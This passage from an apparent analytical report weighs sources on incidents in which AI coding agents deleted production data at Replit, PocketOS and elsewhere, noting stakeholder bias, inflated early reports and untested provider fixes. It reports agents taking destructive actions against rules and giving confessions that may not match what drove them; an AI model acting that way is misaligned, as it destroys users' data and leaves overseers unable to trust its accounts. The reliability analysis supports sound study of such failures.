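Most of these accounts come from people or companies with a stake in them. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time of the post, Railway was defending its product, and Replit's chief executive was answering a public complaint. Where two opposed parties agree, as Crane and Railway do about the request and the token, their account is fairly reliable. The agents' own explanations are much less reliable. Crane's post quotes a long confession in which the agent lists the rules it broke, but a model asked to explain an action produces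 plausible text that may not describe what led to it.

First reports also tended to overstate the damage. On the first day, reports said that the Replit data were gone for good, PocketOS's backups no longer existed, an AI had wiped a television season at TV4, and danniel-porto's database was empty. The TV4 claim was contradicted by the only investigation, and the other three were wrong. Reports from at least a week later are a more reliable guide to what an agent destroyed, but most incidents never get one.

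Nobody has tested the providers' changes against the incidents that prompted them. Separate databases at Replit, the 48-hour window at Railway and the lack of a reset command in Prisma 8 would each probably have prevented the earlier accident or repaired the damage, but none of them would have recalled the email from "Sam".
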